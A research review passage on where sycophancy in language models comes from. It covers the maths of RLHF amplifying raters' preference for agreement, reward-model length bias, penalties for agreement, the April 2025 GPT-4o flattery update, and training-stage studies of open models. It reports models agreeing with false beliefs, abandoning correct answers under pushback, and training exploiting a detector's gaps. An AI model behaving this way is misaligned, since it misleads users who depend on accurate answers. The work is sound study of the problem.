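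Later methods are more precise. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relation between length and reward instead of assuming a straight line. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also targets paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type.

Correcting a reward model's bias toward long answers can make it biased against them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) paired wrong solutions to school mathematics problems with correct ones that were either concise (171 words on average) or verbose (477). A reward model that scores only correctness should pick the correct solution equally often at both lengths. An older reward model picked it more often when it was verbose. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected the training data to avoid rewarding verbosity, picked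 it less often when it was verbose, so they sometimes preferred a concise wrong solution to a verbose correct one.

Fein and colleagues reduced both errors by changing the reward model's activations. They subtracted the average activations for concise solutions from those for verbose ones and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction p. They then replaced each activation vector h with h − (p · h)p, which removes the part of h along p. The reward model therefore represents verbosity, but this is no evidence that it represents a rater who likes verbose answers or skims them.

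Correcting for length may replace one problem with another, even when it succeeds in shortening answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for every token. Its answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused both changes.

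Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out such side effects. They also proved that no score on a fixed set of test answers can rule them out, even for someone who knows the true reward. A developer has to examine what the newly trained policy writes and measure several traits at once.

*BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test from real Arena votes, using pairs in which the voter preferred the shorter answer and the other was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. A reward model that favors length too strongly will do poorly on these pairs, but one that always chose the shorter answer would get a perfect score, so the test can't detect overcorrection.

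### Tired and distressed raters

If tired raters check less, a long shift could change which answer wins. In the worked example, the wrong answer wins when the share of raters who check falls from 30% to 20%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for changes in raters' choices as time on task increases, which a developer could do with timestamps and rater identifiers.

Their main hypothesis is that distress from reading about abuse or suicide all day may lead raters to prefer answers that offer comfort immediately, validate the user without reservation and delay practical advice. The distressing material could be in the preference work itself, or raters could carry the strain over from other jobs, such as labelling harmful content. But most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, and there is little about people who compare chatbot answers.

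Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but have not measured any effect on a trained model. They predict that raters prefer validating answers more strongly as they see more distressing content. Only someone with a company's internal records could check this. They also predict that affected models will be unusually validating when users write about trauma or loneliness, but not when users ask for facts. If a model is equally warm on every subject, a general preference for a friendly tone is the better explanation.

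To test the second prediction, they propose giving models 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and sampling at least five answers to each. The measures include how early validation appears and how much of it there is relative to practical advice. The planned pilot compares versions of the open model Tulu 3 8B from three successive stages of training. Because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for the DPO stage, the pilot can show whether the measures work, but not whether distressed people caused any pattern it finds. Finding the predicted pattern in a commercial model wouldn't prove that raters caused it either, since the developer might have made the model comforting on purpose. Linking the pattern to raters would require records of their working conditions, or an experiment that varies those conditions and compares the resulting choices.

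## How a small preference for agreement becomes a flattering model

Raters may lean towards agreement because they share the user's mistake, want to be kind or have stopped reading. A slight lean, whatever its cause, can produce a model that flatters most of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied, which excludes errors the model would have made without any hint of the user's opinion.

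### From a reward to a policy

The last step of RLHF maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If training finds the exact optimum, the new policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(β r(x, y))

where π_base is the starting model and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. (This β is the reciprocal of the one in the DPO formula.) The new probability of an answer is its old probability times exp(βr), divided by a total, Z, that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 4, an answer that scores 1 point more than another gains on it by a factor of about 55.

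In the example of the flu patient who believes that antibiotics kill viruses, suppose raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 62% of the time, whichever two answers they see. The reward gap, meaning the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones, is then ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.5. If the starting model agrees with the patient 40% of the time, its odds of agreeing are 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. At β = 4, training multiplies those odds by exp(4 × 0.5), or 7.4. The new odds are 4.9, so the trained model agrees about 83% of the time.

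The table shows the same calculation for other values of β, and for a model that starts out agreeing only 1% of the time.

| β | Agreement, starting from 40% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 64% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 83% | 7% |
| 8 | 97% | 36% |

Shapira and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Let g be 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for any other answer. The new agreement rate is the starting model's average of g · exp(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the old rate gives

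change in agreement = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

where the covariance is over the starting model's answers. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers tend to have larger values of exp(βr) than correcting ones.

When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the agreement rate changes by about β × p(1 − p) × the reward gap, where p is the starting rate. Weak optimization therefore increases flattery on a given prompt if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. In the flu example, β = 0.1 gives a rise of 0.1 × 0.24 × 0.5, or 1.2 percentage points.

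As optimization gets stronger, the average reward matters less and the highest-scoring answers matter more. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 19 out of 20 correcting answers score 0 and one scores 5. Agreeing answers have the higher average, and at β = 0.3 agreement rises from 40% to 43%. At β = 1 it falls to 18%, because the policy now produces the rare high-scoring corrections much more often. Rare flattering answers with very high scores could have the opposite effect.

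### When the model is already sure

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model gives each kind of answer half the time, and close to zero when the model nearly always gives the same kind. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification nearly disappears when the starting model is confident of the fact whatever the user thinks. In the table, training at β = 4 adds 43 percentage points to a starting rate of 40%, but only 6 to a starting rate of 1%. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) cites earlier evidence consistent with this, that models may yield to users more readily when they start out uncertain.

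A model's initial certainty protects it less as training pushes harder. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor from any starting point, so at β = 8 the model that started at 1% agrees with the patient more than a third of the time. The starting rate is how often the model agrees after reading the patient's opinion. That rate can be high even if the model answers a neutral question about flu correctly, because it may have learned from pretraining to go along with people who have made up their minds.

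### From raters' choices to the reward gap

In the flu example, the raters' 62% translated directly into a reward gap because every pair of answers had the same odds. Real answers vary, so Shapira and colleagues consider all the pairs that contain one agreeing and one correcting answer, drawn from the starting model. They define the raters' bias on a prompt x as

B(x) = the average of ln(P / (1 − P))

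where P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer in a given pair. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, B equals the reward gap. A positive B then means that weak optimization will increase flattery.

Raters can choose agreement most of the time and still have a negative B, because the logarithm weights lopsided defeats heavily. Suppose four-fifths of the agreeing flu answers sound sensible and beat the corrections 70% of the time. The other fifth give alarming advice, such as doubling the dose, and win only 2% of the time. Agreeing answers win 56% of comparisons overall, but the log-odds are 0.85 for the sensible-sounding answers and −3.89 for the alarming ones, for a weighted average of −0.10. Shapira and colleagues proved that this reversal can happen with any majority for agreement short of 100%.

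A negative B is little reassurance to a developer, though. If the model in this example starts out agreeing 40% of the time, its agreement rate stays below 40% only while β is less than about 0.06. At β = 4 the rate reaches 94%, because the policy drops the alarming answers and keeps the plausible ones.

The bias is towards whatever the user believes, so B can be positive for users on both sides of a question. A dataset with equal numbers of prompts from supporters and opponents of a policy could still teach a reward model to favour agreement.

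When raters don't choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, B and the reward gap can even have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case with four answers and circular preferences in which B is 0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07. They also proved that the gap must be positive if

B > ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the average error in the fitted probabilities for these mixed pairs, and all the true and fitted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With a B of 0.49 and probabilities between 20% and 80%, the fitted probabilities could be wrong by almost 8 percentage points on average without reversing the sign.

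The theory assumes an ideal form of training, in which the reward model learns from unlimited comparisons and can give any answer any score, and the policy reaches the exact optimum separately for every prompt. Real reward models learn from limited data and inherit some biases from the language models they are built on, so a reward gap may not come from the raters. Real policies use the same parameters for every prompt, so what they learn from one user's mistake can affect their answers to others. Most of the results also treat agreement as all or nothing, whereas a real answer might correct the patient in one sentence and partly retract the correction in the next. The 83% figure therefore illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast of how a particular chatbot will behave.

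### Measuring the gap in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from existing benchmarks to find out how often reward models favour agreement. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggests an answer, for example that muscle can turn into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenges the model's previous answer and asks whether it is sure.

The researchers had the language model write 128 answers to each prompt, instructing it to support the user's view in 64 of them and to put accuracy first in the other 64. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

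On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer. On most prompts, answers that corrected the user scored higher. Training a policy against these reward models should therefore make it more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others. The net effect depends on how large the reward gaps are as well as on how many prompts have a higher reward for agreement.

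Instructing a model to write both kinds of answer ensured there were enough of each, but it may have distorted the gaps. A model told to support the user probably also writes more warmly and hedges less, and the researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment. They acknowledge that some of the measured gap may reflect style. The double rewriting used in *RATE* could reduce this problem. Also, not every prompt contains a clear mistake; in one, the user guesses that the model's favourite colour is blue.

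Shapira and colleagues next tested whether the gap predicts behaviour under best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This involves no further training, but a larger N pushes harder towards high rewards, much as a larger β does. They proved that

change in agreement = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Since U depends only on rank, the size of the reward gap doesn't matter, only how reliably agreeing answers outrank corrections. If every agreeing flu answer scored even slightly above every correction, choosing the best of four would raise agreement from 40% to 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%.

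As predicted, when N grew, answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the measured gap favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. This is expected, since choosing answers by their reward produces more of whatever the reward favours. It is more informative that gaps measured on made-to-order answers predicted the direction for a different model's ordinary answers.

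The RLHF version of that second model was also more sycophantic than its SFT version. This is weaker support for the theory, because the researchers used an existing public RLHF version instead of training one against the reward models they had measured.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already found a similar effect on matters of taste. They asked a model for feedback on 300 poems, with the user claiming to like or dislike each one. When an ordinary reward model chose the best of N responses, the feedback depended more on the user's opinion as N increased towards 32.

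The reward models Shapira and colleagues tested are small and fairly old. Fein and colleagues tested four newer ones, using only questions that each reward model got right when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the newer models favoured it between 24% and 58% of the time. An older reward model, based on DeBERTa like the smallest one Shapira and colleagues tested, did so 63% of the time. But when the user suggested the right answer, this older model still failed to favour it 40% of the time, so its errors can't all come from a preference for agreement.

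### People who rate answers to their own questions

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer agreement with a false belief. A rater may find the supportive answer kinder without sharing the belief, or may hold the belief and choose the answer that seems true. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as happens when a product user compares two replies to their own question. The researchers therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that RLHF with such raters produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than RLHF with independent raters.

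Some invented figures show what the conjecture implies. Suppose people who trust antibiotics to cure flu choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. Patients who write a prompt like this one trust antibiotics, so they will choose agreement 80% of the time. If only a fifth of independent raters share the belief, they will choose agreement 40% of the time, and the reward gap will favour correction. If nine-tenths share it, they will choose agreement 75% of the time, so independent raters are little help against a very common mistake. The argument also assumes that people believe what they write, but a contractor told to invent a confused patient may know that flu is viral.

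A fair test would have authors and independent raters judge the same pairs of answers under the same instructions. Existing datasets can't answer this question. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared three datasets whose raters had different roles, but the prompts and answers also differed. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) comes closer to this design. People rated dialogues they had taken part in, and outsiders then answered the same questions about those dialogues as if they had been the users. However, the study examined similarity of style and did not test false beliefs.

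Researchers would also need to ask each rater what they believed about the fact. Authors might favour agreement because they dislike being corrected, rather than because of what they believe. Comparing them with independent raters who hold the same belief would separate the two explanations. Because the conjecture covers both the reward model and the policy, researchers would have to train a reward model on each group's choices and then a policy against each reward model.

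### A penalty for agreement

A developer who can't remove the bias from the ratings can still correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues looked for the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF policy that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. They measured closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They proved that there is exactly one such policy, and that RLHF produces it if the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

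λ(x) = max{0, (1/β) ln(m₁ / m₀)}

Here m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. In the original flu example the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the reward gap and keeps agreement at the starting model's 40%. Every agreeing answer loses the same amount, so the penalty doesn't undo what the policy learned from RLHF about choosing among agreeing answers or among corrections. It also doesn't remove the flattery that was already in the starting model.

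Working out a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of work, and the results might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, which stops agreement from rising on average. Agreement can still rise on some of these prompts if it falls on others. For example, suppose the model starts at 40% agreement on two prompts, one with a reward gap of 0.5 and the other with a gap of −0.5. At β = 4, a shared penalty of about 0.13 keeps the average at 40%, but the model agrees 75% of the time on the first prompt and 5% on the second.

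The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model as judge, a small purpose-built classifier or a probe, but warn that neutrality is hard to distinguish from soft endorsement and that training may exploit a detector's mistakes. Suppose a detector misses a tenth of the agreeing flu answers because they endorse antibiotics only by implication. The starting model then gives open endorsements 36% of the time and implied ones 4% of the time. With a penalty of 0.5 at β = 4, open endorsements fall to 29%, but implied ones rise to 24%. The detector would show a decline in flattery even though total agreement rose from 40% to 52%.

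The developer has to detect agreement and also know that the user is wrong. Otherwise, the penalty will also apply to answers that agree with a patient who correctly thinks flu is viral. Fein and colleagues had a related difficulty when they tried to remove a direction for user agreement from reward models' activations. They could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing warranted agreement or causing other problems.

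Shapira and colleagues have not tested their penalty in training, but there is evidence that simpler ones can work. Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe to recognize sycophantic answers from a reward model's activations, then subtracted the probe's score from the reward. Best-of-N selection with the ordinary reward had made feedback on poems depend more on the user's opinion, but with the corrected reward it made the feedback depend less on it.

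Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, measured whether a user's opinion changes a model's answer, without having to decide whether the user is right. Their grader compared the answer with the model's answers to the same prompt without that opinion, and scored whether the substance changed. They made this score a penalty in a rubric of 89 active criteria, used the rubric to choose the best of several answers to each prompt, and fine-tuned models on the chosen answers. Users' opinions then had substantially less influence on the models' answers, even on topics excluded from training.

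A penalty for agreement may change other traits too, because agreeing answers differ from corrections in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the prompt. Penalizing agreement could therefore make answers longer, and a developer who then penalized length might bring back some of the agreement. However, sycophancy did not change significantly when Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty.

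## Whether raters are the source of flattery

The amplification theory explains how a small preference among raters for answers that agree with them could produce a flattering model. It doesn't establish that raters have this preference, or that it is why existing chatbots flatter. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the usual source for both claims.

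### The original evidence

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots gave more positive feedback on an argument or poem when the user claimed to like it. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a question, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When the user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. The developers had tuned all five models on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause there.

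"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 traits, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. A regression on these traits predicted 71.3% of raters' choices on held-out pairs, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single trait changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was always among the most predictive traits, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

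Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a flattering answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure overstates how much agreement raises the score, because the researchers had selected each flattering answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, while the brief corrections gave no details.

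Crowdworkers also compared the flattering answers with the explained corrections. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to someone else's prompt and couldn't look anything up, so many of those who chose a flattering answer may simply have found it convincing.

Picking the best of several answers with Claude 2's reward model made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But biased feedback and repeated mistakes both became more common during Claude 2's own reinforcement learning. Some flattery was present before reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and SFT had probably contributed, and they blamed human preferences only "in part". According to Yang and colleagues, later papers often repeated the claim about preferences without testing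 the role of earlier training stages.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

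OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". On this account, ChatGPT users' ratings pushed the model towards flattery, while the primary signal pushed against it. OpenAI did not explain whose judgments went into the primary signal.

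Users' approval also affected the decision to release the update. A small number of people had tried it in ChatGPT and seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns.

This is the clearest public case of user feedback contributing to flattery in a commercial model, but it isn't a controlled experiment. The same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no comparison between versions trained with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment.

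### How often raters prefer agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to separate sycophancy from warranted agreement. The model judged whether the claims in a user's message were valid and scored each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly validates the user's view). On a test set of 299 answers, its judgments about inappropriate agreement matched the human majority 92% of the time.

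They applied this grader to three sets of human choices. The margin in the table is how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors asking their own questions | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
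| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries, in a study of diverse values | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak, but a weak preference can still matter. If raters chose agreement with false beliefs 59% of the time, the amplification formula with β = 4 would multiply a model's odds of agreeing by about four. So it matters more whether the preference persists when the user is wrong.

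| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF mostly favoured agreement where it was warranted, and had almost no preference for it on invalid moral claims. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly on those claims. When the stakes for the user were high rather than low, the margin favouring agreement was larger in Chatbot Arena (16.3% versus 7.8%) but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9% versus 12.5%).

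These results fit, but can't confirm, Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate answers to their own questions. The margins for valid factual claims are almost identical in the two datasets. The results do show that "raters like agreement" is too general, because it is true only of some people judging some claims under some instructions.

A reward model might still learn a broader preference for agreement than the raters had. If most claims in a dataset are valid, raters who prefer agreement are usually right. A reward model that can't tell valid claims from invalid ones may learn from those choices to reward agreement with both. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised this possibility but did not train models on the three datasets to test it.

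### Criteria written for automated judges

Flattery can also come from the criteria a developer gives an automated grader. Bhattacharjee and colleagues started with 3,602 values that appear in real conversations with AI and picked 20, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, because they seemed likely to make a grader favour flattery. Without mentioning sycophancy, they asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for each. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

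The researchers used each rubric to train a small Llama model for 1,000 steps, and trained another copy with a rubric that favoured the value's opposite. The models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for the models trained on the opposites, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The difference went in the same direction for all 20 values and grew throughout training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500. Supportiveness had the largest effect, at almost 6 points. When they picked 20 values at random instead, the differences went in both directions.

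A model trained with a neutral grader agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time. The chosen values therefore added only 2 percentage points to a rate that was already high for some other reason, although the gap was still growing when training ended. The experiment shows that well-meant criteria can make a model more flattering even when nobody preferred a flattering answer, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

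### Following models through training

If raters' preferences were the main cause of flattery, flattery should increase sharply during preference training. Yang and colleagues tested this on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tulu 3, whose developers have released versions from successive stages of training.

The researchers used three tests. In SycEval, a user argues against the model's correct answer to a mathematical or medical question. In the opinion test, users describe themselves and their views, then ask the model which side it takes. In ELEPHANT, people mostly seek personal advice, and a grader checks whether the model validates them, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. Higher scores mean more flattery.

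| Test | Model | After pretraining | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tulu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tulu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
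| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tulu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the score after SFT was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and SFT are the main sources of flattery.

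The 92% figure makes the role of preference training look smaller than it is, because the scores don't start from zero. A model that ignored the user would still match the user's opinion about half the time. The lowest ratio in the table comes from Tulu 3's scores on opinions, which were 72.1 after pretraining, 84.8 after SFT and 92.0 after preference training. Preference training accounts for 7.2 points of that 19.9-point rise, or more than a third. The ELEPHANT results support Yang and colleagues much better, since nearly all of the increase came before preference training.

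One of the larger rises came in the last stage of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, when OLMo 3's score on opinions went from 81.8 to 93.5. This stage mainly uses tasks whose answers a program can check, so raters' choices do not obviously explain the increase. However, *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, describes training a reasoning version of the model partly on general chat graded by a language model, and such a grader could favour agreement.

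Yang and colleagues also scored the training data using the direction for sycophancy they had found in each model's activations. The answers used for SFT and for preference training scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets.

The number of examples is a poor guide to their influence, because preference training uses the difference between a chosen answer and a rejected one. In all three model families, the chosen answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones. The direction may also partly reflect a cheerful tone, since the highest-scoring datasets tended to contain words like "pleased" and "glad".

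### Believing the user and backing down

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) argues that studies disagree partly because they measure different behaviours. A user can include a wrong claim in the question or object after the model has answered. The paper tests both with multiple-choice questions on 13 model versions from five families.

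They also separated how much a claim influences a model from how sure the model was to begin with:

gap = ln P(model's own answer) − ln P(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose that after pretraining, a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong one 20%, a gap of 1.1 in log probability. A push of 1.5 towards the wrong answer makes it switch. After further training, the probabilities might be 98% and 1%, a gap of 4.6. The model would then keep its answer even if the push doubled to 3. A test that counts only changed answers would make the model look less sycophantic after the further training.

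Every pretrained model was already influenced by a claim included with the question, and was influenced more by a professor's claim than by one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons between kinds of claim on four datasets. In 196 of 200 cases, the same kind of claim was more influential in both the fully trained model and its pretrained version. Because this behavior is present before supervised fine-tuning (SFT), human ratings of chatbot answers are unlikely to be its source.

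In conversation, by contrast, the pretrained models mostly kept their answers when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while the finished models gave up more than half of the correct answers they had been least sure of. When the user's reply named another answer, the models that had gone through SFT or later stages switched to it on 61–100% of questions, compared with 12–52% when the same suggestion came with the question.

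This habit had appeared by the end of SFT. Preference training then reduced it in Tulu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2, so the effect depends on how developers carry out the training.

These results seem to conflict with the SycEval scores, which were highest in pretrained models. But the SycEval user often gives invented reasons and citations, and in half the trials presents the argument before the model has answered. The objection Yao and colleagues use contains no argument. An argument could easily sway a pretrained model with a small gap even if a bare objection would not.

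### Preference training without human preferences

Blank, Ying and colleagues found a much larger effect of preference training than Yang and colleagues did (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026). They asked OLMo 3 a thousand factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected in eleven ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

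But people had not chosen the preferred answers. In nearly half of the 260,000 comparisons, the preferred answer was the one written by Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one came from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. GPT-4.1 judged most of the others. *Olmo 3* shows why developers like pairs from a strong and a weak model. Training the reasoning version to imitate the strong model's answers lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

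The chosen answers didn't flatter more than the rejected ones. A language model classified 5.93% of the chosen answers and 6.41% of the rejected answers as agreeing with the user. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. Hardly any conversations contained a user objecting to a fact.

Blank and colleagues attribute the increase to the models that wrote the answers. If model C writes every chosen answer and model R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the choices is

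r(y) = ln(P_C(y) / P_R(y))

where P_C(y) and P_R(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to answer y. Training on this reward favours whatever C is more likely to write than R, which can include habits that none of the examples display. Qwen3-32B backed down under pressure 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

To test the explanation, Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on the Qwen pairs alone, and it backed down 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. They also trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of teacher models. The log ratio of the two teachers' rates of backing down explained about three-quarters of the variation in the students' rates. Training only to imitate the chosen answers produced less than half the increase that DPO did.

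Tulu 3's developers had a GPT model compare answers from many different models, and Tulu 3's tendency to back down fell slightly during DPO. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but swapped in the Qwen pairs, that tendency more than doubled.

Filtering the data is unlikely to fix this. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible did not reduce the effect. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also failed to locate the signal in OLMo 3's data and found that a probe for sycophancy responded to much the same tokens as random probes did.

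A model can therefore behave as if its raters wanted agreement when the recorded choices show no such preference. Studies of open models are also limited in what they can reveal about people, because some of these models, including two of the three that Yang and colleagues followed (OLMo 3 and Tulu 3), learned from preferences generated mostly or entirely by AI. Even if preference training has a large effect on these two models' flattery, human raters needn't be responsible, and a small effect wouldn't rule out a large effect of human ratings on other models.

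### Where the example answers come from

Human raters may have influenced these models earlier, through the SFT examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that AI models already tuned on preferences wrote a sizable portion of these examples. A model that learns flattery by imitating GPT-4 could be picking up the tastes of GPT-4's raters, even though the flattery appears before its own preference training.

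The figures for Tulu 3 suggest that this is a serious possibility. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), its developers kept existing answers written by people or leading models, and generated many of the rest with GPT-4o. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote at least 435,000 of the 939,000 example answers (46%), counting only the datasets whose authorship the paper makes clear. Most of these answers concern mathematics, code or exact instructions, which leave less room for flattery, but 100,000 are GPT-4's replies to real users. The two general chat collections written by volunteers and paid workers contribute fewer than 17,000 answers.

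Nobody has measured how much flattery was passed on this way. Yang and colleagues scored the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and found that it activated their sycophancy direction less than the SFT or preference data. But that dataset comes from Reddit votes, so it is weak evidence about the ratings used to train GPT-4. A better test would be to repeat SFT with human-written answers to the same prompts and see whether the model became less flattering.

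Models can't have learned to believe users' claims only by imitating chatbots, because the tendency appeared before chatbot text was common online. Yao and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 in which large pretrained models agreed with users' stated opinions and RLHF made no difference. The evidence from that period is mixed, since a 2023 test of OpenAI's pretrained models found little or no such agreement.

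### From open models to commercial ones

The models that Yang and colleagues and Blank and colleagues trained or followed have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Commercial models are generally much larger, and their developers use human ratings and product feedback that outsiders can't inspect. Size may matter, since Blank and colleagues found that larger models often backed down more. Yao and colleagues found that size did not change how claims influenced answers when they repeated part of their study on models with up to 72 billion parameters, but their main experiments used models of 7 to 8 billion.

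The evidence from commercial models is more relevant but less controlled. Some forms of flattery increased while Anthropic was training Claude 2 against a reward model based partly on human choices. That reward model also learned from AI judgments about harmlessness, and Sharma and colleagues did not train a comparison model without the human choices. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o also lacks such a comparison.

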